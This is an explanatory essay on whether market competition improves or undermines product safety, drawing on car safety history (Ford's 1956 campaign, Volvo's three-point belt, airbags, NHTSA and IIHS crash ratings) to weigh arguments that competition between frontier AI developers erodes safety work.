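# Industries where competition and safety improved together, and how frontier AI compares

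## How competition can raise or lower safety

Companies compete on price, speed and features, and sometimes on safety. In some markets, buyers have chosen the safer product and rivals have had to match it, which is often called a race to the top. In others, firms have lowered their safety standards for fear of losing ground to competitors, which is called a race to the bottom. The difference matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. A common argument is that competition between these companies makes every kind of AI catastrophe more likely, because they cut safety work to move faster, as firms in other dangerous industries are said to have done.

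### The claim that rivals cut safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition can lower safety. Careful development takes money and time, because a company has to test its system, study the likely effects and sometimes hold back a release. Suppose the first company to finish earns the most, the second less, and so on. If one company trims its safety work to go faster, its expected place improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others trim too. They end up in roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. All the companies would be better off if they all kept up their safety work, but none wants to do so alone, which economists call a collective action problem.

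The three, all then at OpenAI, limited their analysis to pessimistic scenarios in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they cited research finding that latecomers often do better.

Concern about such races is now widespread. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest severity, at 3.49 out of 5, and the experts put the chance that it causes catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years at 16.6%. But the description they rated already assumed that racing developers release unsafe systems, so the survey measures how much experts fear such a race and is not evidence that competition leads developers to release unsafe systems.

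AI developers also argue that competition can weaken safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards when it dropped the pledge, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

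*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites past disasters in older industries. As imported cars gained market share, Ford planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank near the rear bumper that could explode in a collision. Boeing rushed out an updated 737, the MAX, to keep up with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. In 1984, a gas leak killed thousands at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, whose owner had cut maintenance and training as profits fell.

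A list of disasters cannot show how often competition leads to disaster, because it leaves out the rivalries that did not end in one. Competition was also not the only problem in these three cases. Ford's president often said that safety doesn't sell, which is a remark about buyers as much as about rivals. The dead at Bhopal included people who lived near the plant and had never bought anything from it. For the 737 MAX, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, cited both pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo and concealment by Boeing. The company had withheld test data showing that one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in the simulator, whereas federal guidelines assume four.

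Drug makers also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues asked why they don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market forces make firms in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. If so, the effect of competition on safety depends on how much of that cost firms bear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which treats competitive pressure as a source of catastrophic risk, also accepts that competition does not always reduce safety.

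### What buyers can and cannot see

Buyers can see a product's price before they pay, but they usually can't see how safe it is. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) uses the standard terms "experience good" for a product that buyers can judge only after purchase and "credence good" for one they can't reliably judge even then. A driver whose brakes wear out early may never learn whether the car was defective, and an owner who never crashes never finds out how well the car would have protected her. Air passengers are in much the same position. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) explains that crashes are so rare, and seem so random across airlines, that they have little lasting effect on which airline people choose. If buyers can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one, they won't pay more for the safe one, and the careful firm has to absorb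 the extra cost.

The risk to their reputation gives companies some incentive to make safe products. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, collected cases in which sales fell sharply after reports of harm. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 5% in 1982, after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Audi's US sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own. A government study later found that driver error was the cause, so buyers' beliefs can reduce sales even when they are wrong. Lost sales are a much weaker penalty when harm is rare, slow to appear, hard to trace or concealed.

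Firms also protect their reputations only if they expect to need them. *Deregulation and Safety* (Savage 2003) describes what economists feared when the United States opened its transport industries to new competitors. "Fly-by-night" firms would charge as much as careful operators, skimp on safety, and leave before customers noticed. New firms would know exactly what training and equipment cost but have little idea what a crash would cost. Firms close to bankruptcy would cut maintenance, knowing that bankruptcy would protect them from claims after a crash.

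Outside testers can assess a product's safety when a single buyer cannot. In 1894 a body of American fire insurers set up the bureau that later became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested electrical devices for a fee and reported on their safety, which let makers of safe devices distinguish themselves from competitors. But a tester's source of income can bias its reports. Dranove and Jin give the example of stock analysts whose employers are paid to sell the shares the analysts assess.

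Under liability law, a firm pays for harm whether or not buyers knew about the danger. A lawnmower maker that expects lawsuits may fit a shield against flying stones even if customers don't understand what the shield is for. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that liability adds much for widely sold goods, where publicity and regulation already push makers toward safety. They cite research on small aircraft, whose makers' liability and legal costs grew about ninefold from the 1970s to the 1980s. Researchers could not link any drop in fatal accidents to that increase. Liability is also a weaker deterrent when a disaster could cause more harm than the company has the money to pay for.

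Insurance could make poor safety a regular expense, provided that insurers charged careless firms more. In aviation they mostly did not. Moses and Savage observed that premiums followed the record of the whole industry, so an airline that skimped on safety paid little extra.

A legal floor is the minimum safety standard that every product on the market must meet. Buyers don't have to understand it, and rivals cannot lawfully undercut it. On its own, it gives firms no reason to exceed the minimum, and how well it works depends on the regulator. In the 737 MAX case, Federal Aviation Administration officials documented instances in which their managers overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's request.

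Some of these remedies do not protect people outside the sale. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who neither make nor buy the product, such as fishermen after an oil spill or families living beside a chemical works. Even well-informed buyers have little reason of their own to pay for a stranger's safety. Polinsky and Shavell are sceptical about product liability, but they think the case for liability to strangers is stronger for this reason. Askell and colleagues expected much of the harm from AI to fall on third parties, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same market failure.

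### The incentive condition

One inequality holds these pieces together. A firm that cares only about profit adds a safety measure if

**extra profit from buyers who notice + losses the firm avoids itself > cost of the measure + profit lost to delay**

The losses a firm avoids for itself include wrecked equipment, damages, fines and higher insurance premiums. Harm to customers counts on the left-hand side only to the extent that customers know about it or can recover damages. Polinsky and Shavell give the simplest case, a $25 chainsaw guard that spares the user $100 in accident losses. Buyers who understand this will pay the extra $25, so the maker fits the guard without any legal pressure. Harm to strangers counts only through liability, fines or bad publicity. Real companies also have other motives, most of which push them towards more care, so the inequality describes something close to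 a worst case.

Suppose a safety measure costs a firm $20 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which the firm itself would bear $10 million. If buyers can't see the measure, the firm spends more than it saves. If they can see it and this brings in $15 million of extra profit, the firm's total benefit rises to $25 million, which exceeds the cost.

| Invented case | Gains to the firm ($m) | Costs to the firm ($m) | Does it invest? |
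|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can see the measure | 15 + 10 = 25 | 20 | Yes |
| Buyers cannot see it | 10 | 20 | No |
| Buyers can see it, but delay costs another $30 million | 15 + 10 = 25 | 20 + 30 = 50 | No |

In every row, the measure prevents $100 million of harm, which is more than it costs the firm, even in the last row. But a remedy that works in one row may fail in another. If the law made the firm bear $30 million of the harm instead of $10 million, the firm would invest even when buyers could not see the measure (30 > 20). The same law would not be enough when the measure causes a delay, because the firm would gain $45 million (15 + 30) against costs of $50 million. A legal floor would require the firm to invest. It would also reduce the cost of delay, because rivals would have to stop for the same work and could not overtake the firm. The firm would also lose the $15 million it gains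 from standing out, once every product on the market had the measure.

### Where competition enters

Competition can raise the reward for safety that buyers can see, because customers with many sellers to choose from can easily switch to a better one. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2015) reports a similar effect on eBay's British site, where a "top rated seller" badge increased demand more in the more competitive markets. The badge certified good service rather than safety, and the study measured what buyers did, so it doesn't show whether sellers improved in order to earn the badge.

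Competition can also lower safety by reducing the profit margins that pay for it. A firm that skimps on safety saves money now but loses its reputation later, so it has a reason not to skimp only while its reputation is worth more than the saving. That reputation is worth little unless customers pay extra for it. *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (Kranton, 2003) shows in a model that firms fighting for market share can cut prices until this premium disappears, so a stable market for high-quality goods may not exist. *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2017) similarly finds that each firm gains less from protecting its reputation as rival products become more alike. Theory does not settle whether competition lowers safety overall, because a firm with many rivals tends to have a smaller market share and so also saves less by skimping.

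The argument about AI rests mostly on the part of the inequality that covers the cost of delay. A monopolist that launches six months late loses six months of sales, but a firm in a close race may permanently lose customers, scarce staff and data. The closer the race and the bigger the prize for coming first, the more a firm loses from each month of testing. Researchers use formal models of AI developers to try to work out how strong this effect is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence. In its experiment, players who were behind showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option.

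More competition should therefore raise safety in markets where buyers can compare products on safety and a few months' delay costs little, but lower it where buyers can't tell how safe products are and the first company to launch takes most of the profit.

### Coincidence, trend and cause

Accident figures can support three different findings, which people often confuse. The weakest is that safety rose while competition rose, as happened in American trucking. In 1980 Congress economically deregulated trucking between states. Economic deregulation removes government control over prices, routes and market entry, but it can leave safety rules in force. Over the following two decades, Savage reports, the number of fatal crashes involving large trucks stayed about level while the miles they drove doubled. The rate of fatal crashes per mile therefore fell substantially, but American roads were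 becoming safer for everyone, thanks to better vehicles, wider use of seat belts and less tolerance of drunk driving.

A finding that safety improved faster than its earlier trend is stronger than a finding that it only improved. To test for this, a researcher fits a line to accident rates from the years before competition increased, extends it forward and checks whether later rates fall below it. A comparison group helps account for improvements that everyone shared. For example, the fatal crash rate for large trucks fell faster than the rate for all vehicles, so safer roads in general don't explain all of the gain.

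Even that does not show that competition caused the rise. Congress also passed safety laws in 1982, 1984 and 1986 that tightened vehicle standards, created a national licence for truck drivers and paid for more roadside inspections. Savage thinks the dangers of deregulation were real and that closer government oversight controlled them. To isolate the effect of competition, one would want to compare similar firms that faced different amounts of competition in the same years and under the same safety rules.

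If competition and safety increased together, even by coincidence, that refutes the crudest form of the claim about AI, that more competition always brings more accidents. It does not refute the more careful claim that safety would have improved further without competition. The evidence on both claims comes from cars sold on their crash-test results, US airlines after economic deregulation, and railroads and nuclear plants exposed to market prices.

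## Volvo and the selling of car safety before ratings

For decades, people who wanted a safe car had to trust carmakers' claims. The US government first published crash-test results in 1979, and for years afterwards carmakers still advertised safety in ways that buyers could not check. Ford used safety to sell cars for a few months in 1955 and 1956 before giving up, while Volvo built its reputation on it.

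### Ford's 1956 campaign

In September 1955 Ford began advertising its new models on their safety, which no carmaker had done on such a scale. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the campaign partly to crash research at Cornell University. The Cornell researchers found that being thrown from the car in a crash, which many drivers believed would save them, more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Ford fitted every car with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly under impact, and it sold lap belts and a padded dashboard as extras. It set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety.

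Chevrolet, a General Motors (GM) brand and Ford's closest rival, advertised horsepower and new styling that year and outsold Ford. In late January 1956 Ford's managers told their publicity staff to play down safety, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned it. The industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell", a phrase Ford's president was still repeating when Ford was selling the Pinto.

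The sales record doesn't support that conclusion. Ford sold 25.5% fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, but the industry sold 26.6% fewer, and Ford's market share rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. The safety extras also sold well compared with other options in their first year, according to Ford's own figures.

| Option on Ford cars | First year | Share of buyers who ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
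| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | about 14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

By another count, belt orders were 11.2%. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, told Congress that the company suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month.

Still, at least six in seven buyers turned down seat belts, which The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design* lists as a $9 option. Ford's share also rose again in 1957, to 30.4%, after its advertisements returned to styling and speed. Safety probably made little difference to Ford's total sales. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* similarly concludes that Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet.

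Falling sales may not have been the only reason for the retreat. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, wrote that GM executives pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes would put people off cars in general. Nader was a critic of GM, but his account is consistent with the company's other actions. GM's safety engineer chaired an industry committee that concluded in an unpublished 1955 report that belts were "not essential for safe driving". Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the findings. Once Ford was advertising belts, GM offered them too, so competition spread the feature even though the market leader would have preferred not to compete on it.

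Buyers had no way to tell a good seat belt from a bad one. In early 1956 Consumers Union, a product-testing group, bought 39 brands and found that two-thirds fell short of minimum performance standards. Buckles broke and stitching tore. The belts that failed included some that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options. The carmakers' association, in which GM had the most influence, had helped block a proposed national belt standard.

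### The three-point belt

In Sweden the pressure came from a customer, the state power company Vattenfall. An employer with a large fleet sees accidents every year, unlike most private owners. Vattenfall had about 1,500 vehicles, and its statistics showed a sharp rise in travel accidents between 1953 and 1954. According to Vattenfall's own history, it asked its vehicle suppliers for belts, and they answered that belts would frighten motorists. Two of its engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, then designed one themselves. For some of their tests they dropped cars with dummies inside from a crane. They settled on a diagonal chest strap. Volvo took an interest in 1956, after a surgeon who advised Vattenfall suggested the idea to Volvo's new chief executive, whom he knew. Some Volvo models had the belt as standard in 1958.

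Volvo then hired Nils Bohlin, who had designed ejection seats for aircraft. The most common belt at the time was a single strap buckled over the stomach, which could injure internal organs in a fast crash, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*. A chest strap alone left the hips free to slide forward. Bohlin ran one strap across the chest and another across the hips and joined them beside the hip, where the driver could fasten them with one hand. The straps press on the ribcage and pelvis, which can take far more force than the abdomen. They form a V that ends at a low anchor beside the seat, according to Portland Volvo, a dealer. The anchor helps hold the lap strap down on the hips under load. Others had patented three-point belts earlier, but Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* calls Bohlin's the first practical one.

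Volvo first fitted the three-point seat belt in 1959, in cars for its home market. By 1963, according to Edmunds' *The 50-year-old Innovation*, every Volvo had it in the front seats, including those sold in the United States. Volvo patented the design but let other manufacturers use it royalty-free, giving up the chance to be the only company selling the best belt while keeping the credit for inventing it.

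### Whether sales or law spread the belt

*The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, from the German patent office (DPMA), says other manufacturers were slow to adopt Bohlin's belt. Hagerty writes that they adopted it quickly, but the American dates support the patent office's account. Federal rules required seat belts in 1968 cars, although makers could at first comply with separate lap and shoulder straps. Kahane, a researcher at NHTSA, writes that the three-point belt arrived in American cars in the 1970s, roughly a decade after Volvo had opened its patent.

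Volvo also sold too few cars to threaten Detroit. Its American sales reached a record 113,267 in 1985, according to Curbside Classic's *The Volvo 240's U.S. Journey*, which was about 1% of the cars sold in the country. So in the United States, the law probably did much more than Volvo's sales to put belts in rivals' cars. Volvo did give lawmakers evidence in a 1966 study of 28,000 accidents involving cars with its belts, which Edmunds describes as a basis for lobbying. But Congress passed its main car safety act that year, so the study is more likely to have influenced the detailed rules that followed than the act itself.

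Fitting belts was not enough, because people had to wear them. Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, put belt use at under 20% of car occupants. In the 1980s, states began to require drivers to wear belts, and use later passed 80%. Low use also undermines Ronan's estimate that Ford's retreat in 1956 led to 200,000 more deaths over the next ten years. That number comes from Ford's forecast that belts in every car would halve road deaths, which could have come true only if most people had worn them.

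Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* estimates that the company's decision to waive its patent rights has saved more than a million lives. This estimate combines two claims. The first, that belts have saved about a million people worldwide, is plausible. NHTSA estimates that all vehicle safety technologies together saved 613,501 lives in the United States alone from 1960 to 2012. The agency's head said in Automotive Fleet's *Seat Belts, Airbags Saved 329,000 Lives Since 1960* that belts accounted for more than half of that earlier count. The second claim, that the open patent saved those people, is much harder to accept. An American patent granted in 1962 lasted 17 years, so anyone could have copied the belt for free from 1979 even without the waiver. Before then, rivals could have paid a royalty or used a different belt.

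### What the brand gained

Safety gave Volvo a reputation and a loyal niche, but never a large market share. The United States became its biggest market in 1974. Fortune (2015) reported that Volvo's US sales peaked at about 139,000 cars in 2004 and had fallen to about 57,000 by 2014, when Subaru was outselling it ten to one. But the name was valuable, and Ford paid $6.45 billion for Volvo Cars in 2000.

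It is hard to separate how much extra Volvo's customers paid for safety from what they paid for the rest of the car. In a press release about its 1982 models, Volvo (1981) named durability and reliability ahead of safety, and said it had designed each model for a particular niche. Volvo's advantage also shrank as other carmakers saw that safety could sell. Around 2012, S&P Global described Volvo's main selling point as under attack, because buyers now wanted safety features and rivals were adding more of them. By then, Mercedes-Benz was advertising a car that could check blind spots and detect a drowsy driver.

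### The monster truck advertisement

In October 1990 Volvo's American company began running a television advertisement in which a pickup truck with enormous tyres drove over a row of cars and crushed every roof except that of a Volvo 240 estate. Deseret News' *Volvo admits staging advertisements for the car that you can believe in* (1990) reported that the production team had reinforced the Volvos' roofs, first with wood and then with steel, and had removed the roof supports from the other cars. Viewers could not have known this, and the attorney general of Texas found out through a tip.

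Volvo withdrew the advertisement, apologised in newspapers and paid Texas $316,250 for the cost of the state's investigation. It blamed its advertising agency and the production company, and said it had learned of the alterations only about a week earlier. The Federal Trade Commission's *Annual Report 1992* records that Volvo and the agency also paid the US Treasury $150,000 each. Volvo's payments came to less than half a million dollars, while its advertising account was worth $40 million. The agency resigned the account after 23 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Awards Ad Account* (1991).

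Volvo was far more careful with its next crash advertisement. The film crew signed statements that they had used no tricks, and two Los Angeles Dodgers employees who normally timed baseball pitches with radar guns checked the cars' speed. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, still had objections in the Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Makes Smash Return*. He pointed out that Volvo had crashed its cars at 30 miles per hour, when most government tests used 35, and had shown a rear-end collision, although side crashes killed three times as many people. An honest demonstration can still mislead if the carmaker chooses the test. Ditlow wanted an independent firm to verify all carmakers' safety claims.

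### Airbags as a selling point

An airbag is easier to sell than a strong roof because a buyer can at least check whether a car has an airbag. American carmakers had resisted airbags for years, partly because they were expensive. A 1984 federal rule required every new car to have either a driver's airbag or self-fastening seat belts by the 1990 model year. In 1988 Chrysler announced that it would put airbags in its whole range, and it then advertised them heavily. Ford and GM moved more slowly and said that customers would not pay extra for airbags.

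However, customers were becoming more willing to pay for airbags. Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, cite surveys in which the share of consumers willing to pay $500 more for an airbag rose from 29% in 1990 to 44% in 1992. They also compared the prices people actually paid for used cars of the same model built just before and just after airbags arrived, and estimate that in 1991 a driver's airbag added between $2,000 and $8,000 to a car's price, in 2010 dollars.

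The study also estimates that the airbag prevented about 20 deaths a year per million vehicles. As a rough illustration, that is one life saved per 5,000 cars over ten years. If 5,000 buyers each pay $2,000 extra for the airbag, together they pay $10 million to save one life. The study's own estimates for the typical buyer range from about $7 million to $13 million per life saved, though they are imprecise.

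The price premium for airbags shrank as they spread beyond the keenest buyers, and by the early 2000s it was negative. A sizeable minority of buyers seem to have preferred a car without airbags, probably out of distrust. News reports in 1996 and 1997 had warned that airbags could harm young children and short drivers.

Economists disagree about how much the market contributed to the spread of airbags. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, concluded that carmakers offered airbags because buyers would pay for them, and that buyers became more willing to pay as they heard from the media and friends how airbags had performed. They took this as a reason to doubt the value of safety regulation. But airbags were rare until the federal rule took effect, and Chrysler said that regulation was the main reason for its decision to fit them. Consumers in focus groups strongly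 preferred airbags to automatic belts, so the law probably made carmakers fit one or the other, and competition pushed them towards the one buyers preferred. Congress later required airbags in all new cars, but many carmakers fitted them before the deadlines.

### Volvo's claims in 2025 and 2026

Volvo still sells itself on safety. *Volvo marks 70th anniversary in the U.S.* (Moody, 2025) introduces the company as a brand known for its commitment to safety. Volvo's list of its own advances now includes automatic emergency braking, from 2008, and a top speed of 180 km/h for all its new cars, from 2020. In 2026, Volvo Cars was still claiming on its American history site that a million lives had been saved, and it added, citing NHTSA, that the three-point belt saves about 15,000 people a year in the United States. Every rival's cars have that belt too, so buyers can't use either number to judge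 whether a new Volvo would protect them better than another new car, but they can now compare cars using independent crash-test ratings.

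## Crash-test ratings in the United States

A crash-test rating is a published grade for how well a car protects its occupants in a standard laboratory crash. Two American bodies issue these grades. NHTSA has run the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) since 1978, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by insurers, has rated cars since 1995. A carmaker can still sell a car that scores badly if the car meets the legal minimum, so ratings improve cars mainly when carmakers expect grades to affect sales.

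### From the crash to the showroom

In 1972 Congress told NHTSA to give buyers comparative information on how well cars protect people in crashes. NHTSA's frontal rating test used the same setup as its test for the legal minimum, in which the whole front of the car hits a rigid barrier, but at 35 miles per hour instead of 30. Because impact energy rises with the square of speed, the faster crash involves about 36% more energy. Every new car had to meet the legal standard, and the harsher test showed differences between them. NHTSA bought its test cars from ordinary dealers, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress. That made it hard for a carmaker to supply a specially strengthened car, like the ones in Volvo's monster truck advertisement.

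Instruments inside a belted dummy record the forces on its head and chest. NHTSA uses these readings to estimate the chance of an injury that would threaten life or need immediate hospital treatment, and awards one to five stars based on that chance. IIHS also measures how far the car's structure pushes into the cabin, because a collapsing structure could injure someone taller or shorter than the dummy. It rates the car's performance in each test as good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

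At first, NHTSA published the injury numbers themselves. It adopted stars after Congress asked in 1992 for something easier to understand, and focus groups preferred them to the alternatives. But stars can make a car seem safer than it is, because people associate them with hotels, one consumer group told GAO, and a three-star hotel is quite acceptable. Joan Claybrook, who headed NHTSA when it launched the ratings, asked for school grades from A to F instead. In *Testimony of Joan Claybrook on suggestions for enhancements* (2007), she also complained that many ratings appeared months after the cars had gone on sale. The National Academies had warned in 1996 that NHTSA crashed only one car of each model, so nobody knew how much a score might change in a second test.

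Most buyers learned the results from sources other than NHTSA. The agency printed 25,000 copies of its 2004 brochure. The magazine Consumer Reports, which published both NHTSA and IIHS results, said it reached more than 13.5 million people a month. IIHS lit and filmed its crashes to broadcast standard and gave the footage to television programmes. Carmakers advertised their five-star scores. Consumer Reports' *Safest New Cars of 2026, According to the IIHS* (2026) still presents the IIHS award winners to car buyers.

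A carmaker that wants a better grade usually has to change the car's structure, which it does when it redesigns the whole model, about every five years. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) found that a model gained an IIHS award it had not held the year before in about 14% of the years when it had a major redesign, and in only 3% of other years. This keeps the cost of delay in the incentive condition low, because the carmaker was going to redesign the car anyway and can plan the extra strength into the new version without holding back a launch.

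Once most cars do well, the grade no longer helps anyone choose between them, and the tester needs a harder test. IIHS has added five tests of how well cars protect people in crashes:

- **1995, moderate overlap:** 40% of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. The full-width NCAP crash mostly tests the belts and airbags, whereas this one concentrates the force on one side and tests whether the cabin holds its shape.
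- **2003, side:** a barrier shaped like the front of a pickup or SUV strikes the car at 31 miles per hour. The barrier in NHTSA's side test imitated an ordinary car, which sits lower. IIHS also used a smaller, female dummy, to encourage side airbags that protect the heads of shorter people.
- **2009, roof strength:** a good grade requires a roof that withstands four times the car's weight before it crushes by five inches.
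- **2012, driver-side small overlap:** only 25% of the front hits the barrier. IIHS designed this test after investigating crashes that had killed or seriously injured people in cars with a good moderate-overlap grade.
- **2017, passenger-side small overlap:** the same crash on the other side.

IIHS can change its tests whenever it likes. When it designed the side test, it told carmakers and NHTSA about the new barrier but did not let carmakers take part in the decision. NHTSA generally publishes a proposal and invites comments, including from carmakers, before changing its tests.

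### Whether an award sells cars

Each year IIHS gives its Top Safety Pick award to cars that do well across its tests. Comparing the sales of winners and other cars would reveal little about the award's effect, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Winners in the late 2010s were about 320 pounds lighter on average than other cars, had lower list prices and used less fuel. They may also have been better built in ways buyers could notice for themselves.

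Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, mainly studied whether ratings that counted weight would push buyers towards heavier cars, but they first had to measure how buyers respond to the existing award. IIHS changes its criteria almost every year, which let them separate the award's effect on buyers from the effect of the car itself. They used registrations of new vehicles in Texas from 2014 to 2019.

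| Model year | What IIHS required for a Top Safety Pick |
|---|---|
| 2015 | "Acceptable" in driver-side small overlap; "good" in moderate overlap, side, roof and head restraint tests |
| 2016 | Driver-side small overlap raised to "good"; at least a basic system to prevent frontal crashes |
| 2017 | Crash prevention system raised to "advanced" |
| 2018 | Headlights at least "acceptable" |
| 2019 | Passenger-side small overlap at least "acceptable" |

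A car with an "acceptable" result in the driver-side small overlap test and "good" results in the others could win the award in 2015 but not in 2016, although it was no more dangerous than before. If its sales fell relative to those of similar cars, the most likely reason would be the loss of the award. Duong and Scott applied this reasoning to the whole market. They controlled for each car's test results, each model's lasting popularity, and anything that affected all of a manufacturer's cars in one city in one year, such as an advertising campaign. This left the effect of meeting or missing that year's criteria for the award.

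They estimate that the award raises demand for a model by about 11%. The average model in their data had 0.6% of the market, so the award would raise its share to roughly 0.66%. Americans bought about 15.8 million new cars and light trucks in 2024. If the Texas result held for the whole country, an average model would gain around 10,000 sales a year.

As a check, the two economists graded the same cars by the criteria of other years. If the award had predicted sales only because better cars earned it, those criteria should have predicted sales too. A clear effect appeared only with the criteria in force at the time. The check is imprecise because the criteria changed only a few times. The method also assumes that buyers did not start to care more about a feature, such as headlights, in the same year that IIHS added it to the criteria.

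The 11% increase in sales includes the effect of dealers and manufacturers promoting a car harder after it wins the award, so it does not show how many buyers look up ratings themselves. But a carmaker deciding whether to strengthen a car would care about the total effect, which the study measures. Most of the extra sales presumably come from rival models, so a carmaker loses customers if its competitors have the award and it does not. Ratings therefore lead carmakers to compete on safety, although the reward shrinks as more cars earn the award.

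### The estimate of lives saved

Carmakers might win awards without saving anyone, if cars that do well in the laboratory do no better on the road. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that better results in IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives in the United States from 1999 to 2024. For each test and year they used this formula:

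**lives saved = F × E × (G_t − G_0) / (1 − E × G_t)**

F is the number of people who died that year in the kind of crash the test imitates. E, the effectiveness, is how much lower the death rate per registered vehicle was for cars with a good grade than for cars with a lower grade. G_0 is the proportion of rated cars on the road that had a good grade when the count began, and G_t is the proportion in the year in question.

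Suppose 1,000 people died, good cars had a 20% lower death rate than other cars, and the share of good cars had risen from 30% to 90%. Then F = 1,000, E = 0.2, G_0 = 0.3 and G_t = 0.9. If no car had earned a good grade, about 1,220 people would have died (1,000 ÷ 0.82). With the original 30% of good cars, the number would have been 6% lower, or about 1,146. The increase in good cars therefore saved about 146 lives.

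The researchers made separate calculations for people with and without seat belts and added up the results.

| IIHS test | Lower death rate in good cars, belted | Lower death rate in good cars, unbelted | Lives saved, 1999–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap | 19% | 44% | 24,920 |
| Side | 47% | 58% | 18,224 |
| Driver-side small overlap | 20% | 25% | 3,592 |
| Roof strength | 19% | 36% | 1,432 |
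| Passenger-side small overlap | 3% | 16% | 185 |

They value these lives at $538 billion, nearly 900 times the $600 million that insurers have paid to fund IIHS and its sister institute. That ratio measures the return on the insurers' money but is a poor measure of the return to society, because it leaves out what carmakers spent on stronger structures and what buyers paid for them.

### How much of the gain belongs to the ratings

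All three researchers work for IIHS, which is evaluating its own programme. Because insurers fund IIHS, it has no reason to please carmakers, but it does have a reason to find that its tests work.

Cars were also becoming safer in these years because federal rules required electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep a skidding car on course, and set side-impact standards that carmakers met with side airbags. To avoid counting those gains, Schumacher and colleagues left out cars without these features from the model years after the rules appeared. The adjustment made little difference. Before they separated people by belt use, their totals ranged from 50,349 to 55,149, depending on which cars they left out. But the adjustment can't correct for differences in the quality of side airbags, which may be large.

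NHTSA has been more cautious. In its 2024 count of lives saved by safety technology, it credited some to the first few years of NCAP but none separately to later NCAP or IIHS ratings. Cars were improving in several ways at once, and the agency had already counted many of those improvements under particular technologies. Schumacher and colleagues reply that the timing supports crediting IIHS. NCAP's frontal test, for example, had been running for more than a decade before IIHS's moderate overlap test began, so it had already had time to change car design. They are less consistent about the new federal roof standard, which they describe in one passage as similar to what a good grade required and in another as low in the marginal range. This inconsistency matters little because the roof test accounts for only 3% of the lives saved.

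A more serious problem is that careful people may choose safer cars. Liu and colleagues estimate that people who drive cars with an IIHS award have driving habits that make them about 22% less likely to die, whatever car they drive. The lives-saved study does not adjust for drivers' age or sex, or for the weight of the car, so some of the effectiveness it measures is probably due to the drivers. In the worked example, lowering E from 0.2 to 0.1 would reduce the lives saved from 146 to 66.

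Separating people by belt use does not remove this problem and may distort the split. Vehicle registrations don't record who wears a belt, and the study found that people in lower-rated cars wore belts less often. If fewer people ride unbelted in higher-rated cars, those cars will have fewer unbelted deaths per registered vehicle even if they protect people no better in a crash. Unbelted people account for more than half of the 48,352 lives.

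An earlier IIHS study, by Charles Farmer in 2005, addressed some of these differences by examining crashes between two vehicles of the same type, one rated good and the other poor in the moderate overlap test. Both drivers were in the same collision, so a difference in how often people crash could not explain the result. In head-on crashes, the driver of the good car had 74% lower odds of dying, with a plausible range of 28% to 91%. Across all crashes between such pairs, the reduction was 34%, but the plausible range included no effect. Liu and colleagues argue that even these comparisons don't fully remove the influence of careful drivers.

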